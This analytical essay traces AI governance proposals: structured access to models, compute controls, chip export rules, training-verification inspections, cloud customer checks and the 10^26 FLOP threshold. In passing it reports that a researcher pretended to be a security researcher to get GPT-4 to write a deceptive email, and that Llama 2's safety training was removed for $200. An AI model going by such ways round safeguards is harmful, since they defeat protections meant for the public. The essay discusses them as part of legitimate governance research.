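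| Assessed risk | Example | Terms of access |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | No extra restrictions |
| None found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that reads and summarises scientific literature as well as a person | Limits on giving weights to high-risk parties, and close monitoring for perhaps 12 months |
| Severe risk in some uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would evade them | Identity checks on customers, limits on fine-tuning, banned uses and strict monitoring |
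| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release, protection against theft and possibly deletion |

Most of the restrictions in the table's right-hand column had been proposed earlier. Shevlane had already suggested vetting users, controlling fine-tuning, banning some uses and withdrawing capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues make the vetting more specific by calling for identity checks, which they refer to by the banking term "know your customer", but its purpose is the same. The 2022 plan for the research resource had also linked access to risk, by reserving its stricter application process for models that people could easily misuse.

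The white paper adds a fixed scale. In 2022 a developer or host would have judged how risky a model was and chosen the restrictions. On the 2023 scale, the assessment determines the restrictions, and the highest risk level rules out any release, however carefully the developer structures access. The scale is also one of the standards that a regulator might enforce. Shevlane had raised the possibility of "legal backing" but had not said which test results would trigger which duty.

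### Power, concealment and leaks

Shevlane addresses at length the criticism that structured access leaves too much power with developers, who may decide badly or in their own commercial interest. He replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, just as the law forbids shops from selling alcohol to children. Open release lets each person use a model freely but gives nobody a say in how others use it. It may also do little to help people with less power, since an employee who downloads a workplace surveillance system, for example, still can't use it to monitor their boss.

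The point about collective control seems right, but it does not fully answer the criticism. Freedom to use the model still matters to a researcher whose findings would embarrass the developer, or to a small company that wants to compete with the developer. They would need an outside body to appeal to, but in 2022 OpenAI itself decided which uses of GPT-3 to allow.

Enforcement is another difficulty. When a link to *Sharing Powerful AI Models* appeared on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, one commenter objected that thorough monitoring would take a lot of labour and that people with forbidden purposes would hide them. Anderljung's colleague hid their purpose by posing as a security researcher to get GPT-4 to write a deceptive email. Identity checks help to keep out known offenders and make bans harder to evade, but verified customers can still lie about their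 purpose.

Before the LLaMA leak of 2023, Meta had vetted people and then given them the weights, an arrangement Shevlane had warned against a year earlier. Information given to a chosen group is easily passed on, and the people who posted the weights did so in breach of Meta's terms of use. A cloud service, by contrast, can require a login every time. The leak is therefore a good argument for keeping weights on the developer's servers, not an example of structured access failing.

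A cloud service is not necessarily secure. Thieves could take the weights from the servers, and users can imitate a closed model by training another on its answers, as the makers of Alpaca did cheaply. Shevlane had foreseen this kind of copying and suggested quotas on requests, but a quota high enough for a business customer would probably not stop copying on such a small scale. The leak also made restrictions elsewhere less effective, because refusing a harmful request prevents little if a model that anyone can download will answer it just as well.

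### Access for evaluators since 2023

Later work concentrates on outsiders who test models for developers, governments or the public. In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* still found that insufficient access ruled out many audits and evaluations, especially of the most advanced systems. Technical obstacles have since become a weaker reason to refuse access. OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software, has developed ways for researchers to run approved analyses on a company's system without seeing the company's secrets. But *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) notes that the company could approve or refuse every research question in projects up to that point, and suggests legislation for cases where a system's owner will not cooperate.

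Evaluators now get access to some leading models before the public does, though often briefly. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Evaluators can usually only send requests and read the answers. Such tests may miss dangerous capabilities that further training or examining the model's internals would reveal.

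The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define the word. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. For a minor update, it might be enough to let evaluators prompt the model and read its answers, with minimal information about it. A significant jump in capability might require some view of the internals, such as output probabilities, and substantial information about the model. Full access to the internals, including fine-tuning, would suit a dramatic advance or a release that depends on the test results. This scale gives evaluators more access as a model becomes more dangerous, whereas the white paper's scale reduces public access.

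With deeper access, a malicious evaluator could misuse a version of the model that lacks safeguards, and a careless one could leak trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised document rooms. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI*, likewise recommend that security concerns not hinder safety-critical evaluation.

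The 2023 texts *restate* structured access itself, along with vetting customers, controlling fine-tuning and withdrawing a model after release. They *extend* the scale that ties access to assessed risk by turning a developer's judgement into a standard that a regulator could enforce. Bucknall and Trager's detailed specification also *extends* research access. The preparation view is better supported here than on open release, since by the middle of 2022 Shevlane and colleagues had described what a developer should do and OpenAI had been doing much of it for two years. Neither had settled who could overrule a developer that refused access, and the European code leaves much of that decision with the companies because it does not define "appropriate".

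## Computing power as a point of control

Structured access controls what people do with a finished model. Controls on computing power let a government act before a model is trained, because anyone who wants to train a leading model must first buy or rent thousands of specialised chips. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, was among the first to argue that governments could use this need for chips to influence AI development.

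Tim Hwang, then affiliated with the MIT Media Lab, reasoned that a country's policy depends on what it can control in practice. He expected research, software and specialists to become harder to control, because AI researchers publish openly, anyone can download the main software tools, and more people learn machine learning every year. The chip industry, by contrast, has few companies, and its factories are large and hard to move. An advanced plant could cost up to $20 billion. In 2016, the Taiwanese company TSMC had 59% of the world market for making chips that other companies design. In 2017, Nvidia had almost 73% of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most AI training.

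Hwang concluded that hardware is more centralised than software or data, easier to monitor and less able to escape regulation. Hwang suggested export controls, subsidies for domestic chipmaking and standards for chip design, but did not say which developers a rule would bind or how an official would check on them. Unlike the 2023 proposals, the paper mostly covers the risks of surveillance, unemployment and rivalry between the United States and China, with little about general-purpose models that might be dangerous in themselves.

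Hwang also warned that computing power might not remain a useful point of control. AI systems might come to need less computation by learning from fewer examples or reusing what they had learned elsewhere, and worries about losing access to chips could speed up that research. But Hwang also saw a trend that makes chips more important. Developers can sometimes replace real-world data with more computation, for example by having a robot arm practise in a simulation or a game-playing program practise against itself. This trend helps the large companies that already own many chips.

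### A small literature

Much of the early detail came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. In 2020 CSET's Saif Khan and Alexander Mann explained why advanced AI needs specialised chips, and argued that the concentration of the chip supply chain in the United States and a few allied democracies created an opportunity for export controls. In 2021 CSET published a detailed map of that supply chain, showing which countries were strong at each step. This research focused on national competition and was written for security officials.

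People worried about AI safety took up the subject more slowly. In 2021 Markus Anderljung and Alexis Carlier included compute in a list of research questions for AI governance. That October Lennart Heim, who had trained as an electrical engineer, published a series of online posts that drew on their list. Heim gave several reasons why governments might find compute easier to govern than talent, ideas or data:

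- It takes up physical space, sometimes a hall the size of a football field.
- It needs a lot of electricity, and water for cooling.
- A few cloud companies own much of it, and some of the best chips, such as Google's, were available only as a rented service.
- The supply chain is highly concentrated, so somebody could monitor it.

Heim reported that people in the field seemed to agree on the goal of restricting less cautious developers' access to compute, but not on any concrete policy. Heim based this impression of a shared goal on initial research and conversations, not a survey.

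Heim acknowledged that the work was a research trial of roughly 300 hours, done partly to test whether the subject suited him, and that he was more confident about the engineering than about what the trends meant for AI. Few people had studied how much compute AI developers used, and developers rarely published the figures. In a footnote, Heim guessed that governments would tighten export controls on AI hardware within the next few decades, and might even classify it as weaponry. The United States tightened its export controls within a year.

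The safety literature provided little basis for the policies that followed. At the end of 2021, it contained a good argument for paying attention to chips but almost nothing about what to do next.

### The export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration announced new controls on sales of chip technology to China. The controls blocked companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling China their high-end AI chips, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They also covered software for designing advanced chips and equipment for making them. *United States Announces Export Controls* adds that they applied to foreign manufacturers too. All high-end chips depended on American technology somewhere in their production, so China could not simply order equivalent ones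 from another country. Chips for consumer uses such as gaming were exempt.

The official reasons for the controls were strategic. In a speech three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser, had said that the United States once aimed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of its rivals in key technologies. JD Supra's *Export Controls on Chips to China* quotes him as saying that it now had to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, describes Sullivan as an architect of the controls. The Commerce Department also worried that China might use the chips to develop weapons or abuse human rights.

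The method was not new either. Swanson (2022), in *Biden Administration Clamps Down on China's Access to Chip Technology*, compared the controls to the Trump administration's earlier measures against the telecoms company Huawei, but found the new controls much wider. Hwang's paper had described older precedents. The Commerce Department had long required a review before companies could export computers above a certain performance level to some countries, and in 2015 the Obama administration restricted sales of advanced processors to Chinese research sites linked to the supercomputer Tianhe-2.

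The safety literature seems unlikely to have had much influence on the export controls. They depend on where a buyer is and what the chip can do, and a careful Chinese developer faces the same ban as a reckless one. CSET's influence is more plausible. It had recommended looking at export controls two years earlier, and its founding director, Jason Matheny, worked on technology and national security in the White House from 2021. But a personal connection shows only how the idea could have reached officials. Officials who knew about the 2015 precedent could have arrived at the same policy without reading a CSET report. Trade and military policy explain both the purpose and the legal form of the controls, while research may have helped officials choose which parts of the supply chain to target.

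The controls were still useful to people who wanted to govern AI for safety. They showed that a government could restrict compute, and their weaknesses gave researchers specific problems to solve. An export ban blocks harmless uses of a chip along with dangerous ones, and a Chinese company could rent the banned chips over the internet. Two papers in 2023 addressed these problems.

### Verifying what the chips have trained

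In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, asked how a government could check that nobody was using large numbers of AI chips to break agreed rules on training. Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model. Shavit based his approach on the nuclear inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The same type of centrifuge can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, and inspections allow countries to have the power stations without the bombs. Similarly, if the United States could check what Chinese companies did with AI chips, it might not need to ban chip sales to them.

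The rules could concern the total compute in a training run, the training data, or how well the finished model does on certain tests. The scheme, published in March 2023, would enforce them in five steps:

1. **Count the chips.** Governments track advanced AI chips from the factory onwards and keep a directory of their owners. Shavit thought this feasible because fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make such chips.
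2. **Log their activity.** At random moments the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, pauses the chip and copies the portion of the model's weights in its memory. It also computes a hash, a short code that in practice only this exact copy would produce. The owner stores the copy, and the hash stays on the chip or goes to a trusted server.
3. **Keep a training transcript.** The developer records the training data in order, the settings, and versions of the model saved along the way.
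4. **Inspect a random sample.** Inspectors choose chips from the directory, confirm the serial numbers, look for tampering and collect the hashes.
5. **Match the logs to a transcript.** The developer has to produce a transcript that leads to the logged weights. Inspectors rerun a few segments of the training and compare the results. They do this on an isolated set of computers that both sides trust, so that the developer's secrets stay private. If the transcript is genuine, they can then check whether the run followed the rules.

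Random sampling works because a large training run leaves traces on many chips. Suppose a forbidden run uses a fraction *q* of a company's chips, and each of those chips has a probability *w* of holding an incriminating log. One inspection finds evidence with probability *qw*, and *n* inspections all miss it with probability (1 − *qw*)^*n*. To catch the run with probability *p*, inspectors therefore need

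*n* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *qw*).

For example, a company that owns 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips might spread a run of about 10^25 FLOP over a year. The run would need only 314 chips at full speed, so *q* is about 0.3%. If each chip logs its weights every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips in the run will have at least one log after a month. Inspectors would then need to make about 770 inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching the run. Logs from before the run passes the legal limit can't show that it broke the limit, so Shavit promises reliable detection only for runs at least twice as large as the limit.

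Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to police training runs of this size worldwide. If there were ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. That staffing looks manageable, but the number of inspectors needed grows in proportion to the world's stock of chips, and the estimate covers only the inspections.

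The matching step is much harder. It adapts proof of learning, a technique that Hengrui Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to help people prove they had trained a model themselves. Other researchers soon found ways to fool it. Shavit's version would have to withstand a government that knows the real transcript and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than it spent on training. No proven method existed, and Shavit left the problem to future research.

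The logging step had problems too. AI chips also run other heavy calculations, such as climate models, and the firmware had no straightforward way to distinguish these from AI work. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, at least at first. Chip makers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which lacked the necessary security features. Shavit presented the scheme as a high-level design with a list of problems to solve, and said it was not ready to implement.

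### Checking who rents the chips

The second proposal needed no new technology. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) called for the US government to make cloud companies identify their largest AI customers, much as banks must identify people who open accounts. The paper came out in October 2023, two years after Heim's research trial.

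Janet Egan and Heim argued that renting out chips gives a government more control than selling them. Once a chip has left the country, its maker cannot recall it or see what the buyer does with it, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into one powerful system. A cloud company knows how much compute each customer uses and can cut the customer off at any time. Egan and Heim therefore opposed a complete ban on Chinese use of American cloud services, because a ban might only push Chinese customers towards suppliers that the United States could not monitor.

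Cloud companies bill by the hour for each chip, so they can easily estimate how many operations a customer has bought. Under the scheme, when a customer approached a threshold, initially set near the compute used to train models like GPT-4, the cloud company would ask for proof of incorporation, the names of directors and owners, and the general purpose of the work. It would check the answers against government registries, keep records, and report the customer to the government if the customer matched a high-risk profile, for example because its funding was unclear or it wanted far more compute than current leading models need. Companies on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, would need a licence to rent compute above the threshold.

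Egan and Heim took warnings as well as ideas from banking. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports, but also to more evasion, as customers split large deposits into amounts below the $10,000 reporting limit. An AI developer could similarly divide a project between several cloud companies. The obvious remedy is for those companies to share information about their customers, but US competition law might prevent it.

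A more basic difficulty is verifying a customer's stated purpose. Some cloud services are designed so that even the provider cannot see a customer's data. Egan and Heim suggested looking at the type and number of chips and how they are connected. The provider already knows these details, and they tend to differ between training a model and running one. They might reveal a large training run, but they would not show whether the model was dangerous.

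The scheme would also miss developers that own their chips unless the government extended it to them, an option Egan and Heim left for further research. This is a large gap for a safety policy, because Google and Meta own enough compute to train leading models themselves, but it matters little for a policy aimed at foreign customers.

Egan and Heim credited Microsoft and other researchers with proposing customer checks for AI compute before them. An older government version dates from January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. That order was a response to hackers renting American servers and had nothing to do with training AI models. President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 applied the same kind of check to foreign customers who rent enough compute for a very large training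 run.

### The 2024 synthesis and its critics

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* brought this work together in February 2024. Girish Sastry of OpenAI, Heim and Haydn Belfield led a group of 19 authors that also included Anderljung, Egan and Miles Brundage. In a footnote, they credit Hwang as among the first to highlight the role of compute in AI governance. Shavit had already cited the paper in March 2023 as forthcoming, so the group must have been working on it before most of that year's policy announcements.

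The paper gives four reasons for governing compute. Large data centres are detectable, governments can exclude people from using chips, they can measure how much compute someone uses, and a few companies dominate the supply chain. Hwang or Heim had made each of these points in some form by 2021. The paper mainly adds a long list of possible uses, which range from modest ones, such as an international registry of AI chips, to drastic ones, such as chips that stop working when a digital licence expires, or training runs that cannot start until several parties approve them, an idea modelled on the locks on nuclear weapons. The paper describes many of these ideas as sketches, and its authors disagreed about which, if any, would be desirable.

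Sastry and colleagues also discuss several objections at length. One is that algorithms keep improving, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. Chips also get cheaper, and developers may learn to spread training over many small data centres that are harder to find. Sastry and colleagues reply that the leading developers benefit from the same progress. As long as more compute produces better models, the most capable ones will still come from a few companies with enormous data centres, which governments can still regulate.

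This reply works if the main danger comes from whichever model is the most capable at the time. It is much less convincing if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when a better model appears, and every year more people can afford to train one like it. Specialised models are already a problem because they can need far less compute. The protein model AlphaFold 2 needed about a hundredth as much as a model like GPT-4. Controls on training also do little once a model's weights are public. Researchers used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety training from a version of Llama 2. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute controls will weaken over time, and suggest that society use the most powerful models to build defences during the delay, so the value of the controls depends on how well people use that time.

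Monitoring computation also raises privacy concerns, because people use computers for almost everything and a government could learn a great deal about them. Sastry and colleagues propose leaving ordinary computers alone. They estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and only about one in 400,000 of all chips. Renting enough compute for the training runs covered by Biden's order would have cost at least $100 million, far more than any private individual could afford. The proposal seems to protect individuals well, but it protects companies less, because their plans and technical secrets would end up in government files that spies and competitors would like to steal. Exempting ordinary computers could also become impractical if people learn to train large models on many gaming chips at once.

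Critics including Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard have warned about the concentration of power. A government that decides who may use large amounts of compute could favour some companies or suppress dissent, and large companies might use the rules to keep out competitors. A switch that lets a regulator turn off chips remotely would also attract hackers. Sastry and colleagues recommend legal limits on what regulators may demand, appeals to the courts, public reports and a review of the rules at least once a year. Shavit, by contrast, argues that private companies with huge numbers of chips already have a lot of power, and that monitoring would make them answer to the public.

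Both sides have a point, but the proposed safeguards depend on courts and legislatures that work well. In a country without them, the same tools would strengthen whoever is in charge. This objection applies more strongly to remote switches and licences than to customer checks, which give a government information but no direct control over the chips.

### Chip tracking in 2026

By 2026 the practical debate had narrowed to the simpler question of where the chips are. Smugglers have taken advanced AI chips to China despite the export controls, although nobody knows how many. In June 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Nvidia about its compliance with the controls, citing recent criminal cases over smuggled chips (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Probes NVIDIA's Compliance With Export Control Laws and Regulations*, 2026).

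The controls have also changed. President Trump decided in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, though Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported in February that none had been sold. A policy that began as an attempt to keep the largest possible lead had become negotiable within about three years. Any safety plan that relies on export controls runs the risk that governments will relax them for commercial or diplomatic reasons.

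The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips, through inspections, statements from companies, or signals from the chips themselves. In November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, had called the bill's tracking requirements untested and potentially infeasible. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia staff had privately said they could do the tracking. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

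In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes that the tool could indicate which country a chip is in, but that Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, favours a system in which servers at known locations send signals to a chip and time its replies. Since no signal can travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds for the round trip must come from within about 1,000 kilometres. Inspectors would visit suspicious cases. CSET judges that the system would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a substantial but manageable cost. It also warns that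 location checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention, and recommends letting companies test different methods before the government chooses one.

Even a perfect system for locating chips would do much less than Shavit proposed. It would show whether a chip was in Malaysia or China, but not what it was computing. Hwang's claim that hardware is easier to monitor than software is probably still right, but eight years after he made it, the United States was still debating how to find out where its most closely controlled chips had gone.

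The general case for governing AI through compute is *restated* in the 2023 texts, since Hwang and Heim had published its main points by 2021. Customer checks are *extended*, since the cloud rule proposed in 2021 was about hackers and the 2023 versions added a compute threshold and a focus on training AI models. Shavit's complete verification scheme is *new*, although it combines older parts, including proof of learning, nuclear-style inspections and the secure hardware recommended in a 2020 report on checking developers' claims. The preparation view therefore holds for the argument for governing compute but not for most of the policies. Officials created the export controls, the one strong measure in force before ChatGPT, to solve a different problem.

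## The training-compute threshold

The case for governing AI through chips does not settle how much computation should attract a regulator's attention. One answer, 10^26 operations in a training run, appeared in congressional testimony in June 2023, in *Frontier AI Regulation* in July, and in a presidential order in October.

### Measuring a training run

Researchers had been counting the operations used in training for years. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, estimated that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim and colleagues, found slower growth, with compute doubling roughly every six months since 2010. Compute grows about elevenfold a year at the faster rate and fourfold at the slower one. The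 growth rate determines how soon developers reach a fixed threshold. If the threshold is five times the compute of the largest existing model, they reach it in about eight months at the faster rate and fourteen at the slower one.

Scaling laws linked the compute counts to model performance. In a 2020 paper, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, falls smoothly as compute *C* grows, roughly in proportion to *C*^(−0.05). Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, called the paper probably the strongest technical signal of the importance of computing power.

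Particular abilities can still improve abruptly as training compute grows. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025) puts one such jump, in arithmetic during the development of GPT-3, at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Regulators can use a scaling law to predict how well a larger model will guess the next word, but not how much compute it takes before a model can help someone build a weapon, so any FLOP figure they pick for that risk is a guess.

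The count itself is simple. For most language models,

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to predict a token. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which required 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The 10^26 FLOP threshold was about 317 times higher. Since DeepMind's work on Chinchilla in 2022, a common rule of thumb has been to use about 20 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. Developers choose the number of parameters and tokens before training starts, so they can tell a regulator in advance whether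 a model will exceed the threshold.

None of this work attached a legal duty to the total computation used to train a model. The nearest precedent was the old American export review for fast computers, which concerned a machine's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists only four works that suggest such thresholds, the oldest of which is *Frontier AI Regulation*. The list omits testimony that Congress heard a few months before *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared.

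### Three testimonies and an appendix

Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had left the White House and was running the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works extensively for the US government. On 8 March 2023, his testimony *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023) advised a Senate committee to consider tracking where AI hardware goes and what people use it for, but gave no compute figure.

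In *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 April, Matheny proposed using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models. As examples of large ones, he gave clusters of 1,000 AI chips, training runs of 10^27 "bit operations" and models with 100 billion parameters. On 22 June, in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), he gave a House committee the same list, except that the training figure was 10^26 operations.

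The change may be smaller than it looks. Matheny did not define a bit operation, but the chip export rules of October 2022 multiplied the number of operations by the bit length of the numbers involved. Counted that way, 10^27 bit operations would be about 6 × 10^25 operations on 16-bit numbers. The limits were also rough. GPT-3, a model from 2020, exceeded the parameter limit but fell far short of the training limit.

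Anderljung and colleagues published the same figure two weeks after the June testimony, in an appendix on how a law might define frontier AI. The white paper does not list Matheny as an author or thank him. Anderljung and colleagues found the definition difficult because a rule covering development has to identify a model before it exists and can be tested. They offered several options but wrote that they had no definite recommendation.

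"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) considered treating any foundation model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 FLOP, as potentially dangerous. The paper favored this option because it is simple and objective, because a developer can apply it before training, and because anybody who can afford that much compute can probably afford to comply with the rules. A few paragraphs later, it used the number differently, as a possible blanket exemption for models *below* 10^26 FLOP, to reassure small companies and academics.

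A model above a regulatory threshold is regulated because of its training compute, whereas a model above an exemption limit only loses its automatic exemption, and the regulator still needs another reason to include it.

They also described two flaws. The first is that algorithmic progress makes a fixed threshold less effective over time, as it does chip controls. They suggested that a formula could lower the threshold based on how new models perform on standard tests, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a threshold set at 10^26 FLOP in July 2023 should have fallen to about 6 × 10^24 by July 2026, well below the estimated compute of GPT-4. A falling threshold would keep pace with the danger, but it would also cover more and smaller companies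 every year, losing the advantage of applying only to rich developers.

The second flaw is that somebody could download an open model trained with slightly less compute than the threshold and train it further. Anderljung and colleagues suggested some minimal requirements for releasing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold. That would have extended the rules to models trained with 10^24 FLOP, only about three times the compute used to train GPT-3.

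Another option in the appendix is to replace the fixed number with an exemption for any model that regulators expect to be weaker than one already shown to be safe. The exemption would grow as knowledge improved, but someone would have to judge whether a new algorithm or dataset makes a model riskier, using information that developers want to keep secret. Governments chose a FLOP count, probably because it requires no such judgement.

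### Executive Order 14110

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October, turned the example into a legal duty. It covered three things:

- **Large models.** Companies had to report any training, current or planned, that used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. They also had to describe how they protected the weights and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.
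- **Biological models.** For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the same duties began at 10^23 operations.
- **Computing clusters.** Owners had to report the location and total power of large clusters, as Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* describes. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* gives the limit as a capacity of 10^20 operations (per second) in a single data centre with very fast internal connections.

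The cluster limit corresponds to about 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would need less than twelve days to reach 10^26 operations. Some news reports confused total operations with operations per second. For example, CIO Dive described the model threshold as 10^26 operations *per second*, which would take a million of these clusters.

The order was a reporting rule and did not oblige companies to run the tests. Heim and Koessler note that it still put pressure on them, because a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible. The order also did not specify what would happen if a model did badly. Helen Toner of CSET told *Time* magazine that this was "totally unclear" (Henshall, 2023, *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*). The administration used the Defense Production Act as the order's legal basis, as Matheny had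 proposed in April. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, called this use "very aggressive", but did not expect a challenge from companies that were already cooperating.

Officials said little in public about why they chose 10^26. A senior official told reporters that the threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market", CIO Dive reported. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who attended a briefing, told Henshall much the same, and added that officials expected it to catch the next generation. The research group Epoch estimated that training GPT-4 took about a fifth of the threshold amount of compute. So officials seem to have set the threshold by looking at existing models, not by working out how much compute makes a model dangerous.

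RAND's role in the drafting is better documented than its influence on the threshold. Senator Ted Cruz, in a hostile letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), cited a *Politico* report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section containing these duties. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz does not discuss the threshold in the letter.

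The order could plausibly have taken its threshold from Matheny's testimony, perhaps by way of the white paper, but the matching figure is weak evidence that it did. GPT-4's estimated training compute was about 2 × 10^25, so anyone who wanted to exempt existing models and preferred a power of ten would have arrived at 10^26. The combination of the reporting duty, the list of clusters and models, and the choice of statute is more distinctive, and Matheny's April testimony contained all three.

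### The number in other laws

President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025. The following month, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) still reported no known model above 10^26 operations. The main threshold therefore seems to have lapsed before any publicly known model crossed it, though companies also had to report planned training runs, which may not have been public.

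The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider can argue that its model is safe despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users. Heim and Koessler report that by July 2024 one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially crossed the threshold, and that others, including GPT-4, had probably done so.

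| Line or model | Training operations | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| US threshold for biological models | 10^23 | 0.3 |
| GPT-3 | 3.15 × 10^23 | 1 |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | 32 |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2 × 10^25 | 63 |
| US general threshold | 10^26 | 317 |

Heim and Koessler attribute the gap between the American and European thresholds to different aims. The American order was meant to cover models beyond any that existed, which might have unforeseen abilities. The European law also covers the leading models of its day, because it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. If that standard rises as models improve, the 10^25 threshold will have to be raised.

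In the United States, states continued to use the higher figure of 10^26 operations. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which combined that figure with a training cost of at least $100 million, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53, the 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish safety policies, kept 10^26, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses it.

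Federal policy has since turned towards measuring models' abilities directly. In June 2026, Trump issued an executive order directing agencies to develop classified tests of what models can do in cyberattack and defence. According to DLA Piper (2026), the results will determine which models count as a "covered frontier model" under a voluntary framework. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls the order a notable departure from Trump's deregulatory approach.

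### What the count leaves out

Sara Hooker of the AI company Cohere, one of the white paper's 24 authors, became one of the threshold's best-known critics. In July 2024 she argued that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024) reports both her view and that of Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, who thought the measure had emerged in good faith but was already becoming obsolete because developers were doing more with smaller models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* adds that risk also depends on the training data, the safety work and the setting in which people use a model. Cohere and Hugging Face have a commercial interest in light regulation, but the technical argument doesn't depend on that interest.

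The threshold may also change what developers do. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told Henshall that companies might aim for the same performance with slightly less compute, particularly if reporting put their trade secrets at risk. This would sometimes be harmless, because a company that simply trains a smaller model usually gets a weaker one. It is a problem when the company keeps the model's abilities while reducing the compute that counts toward the threshold.

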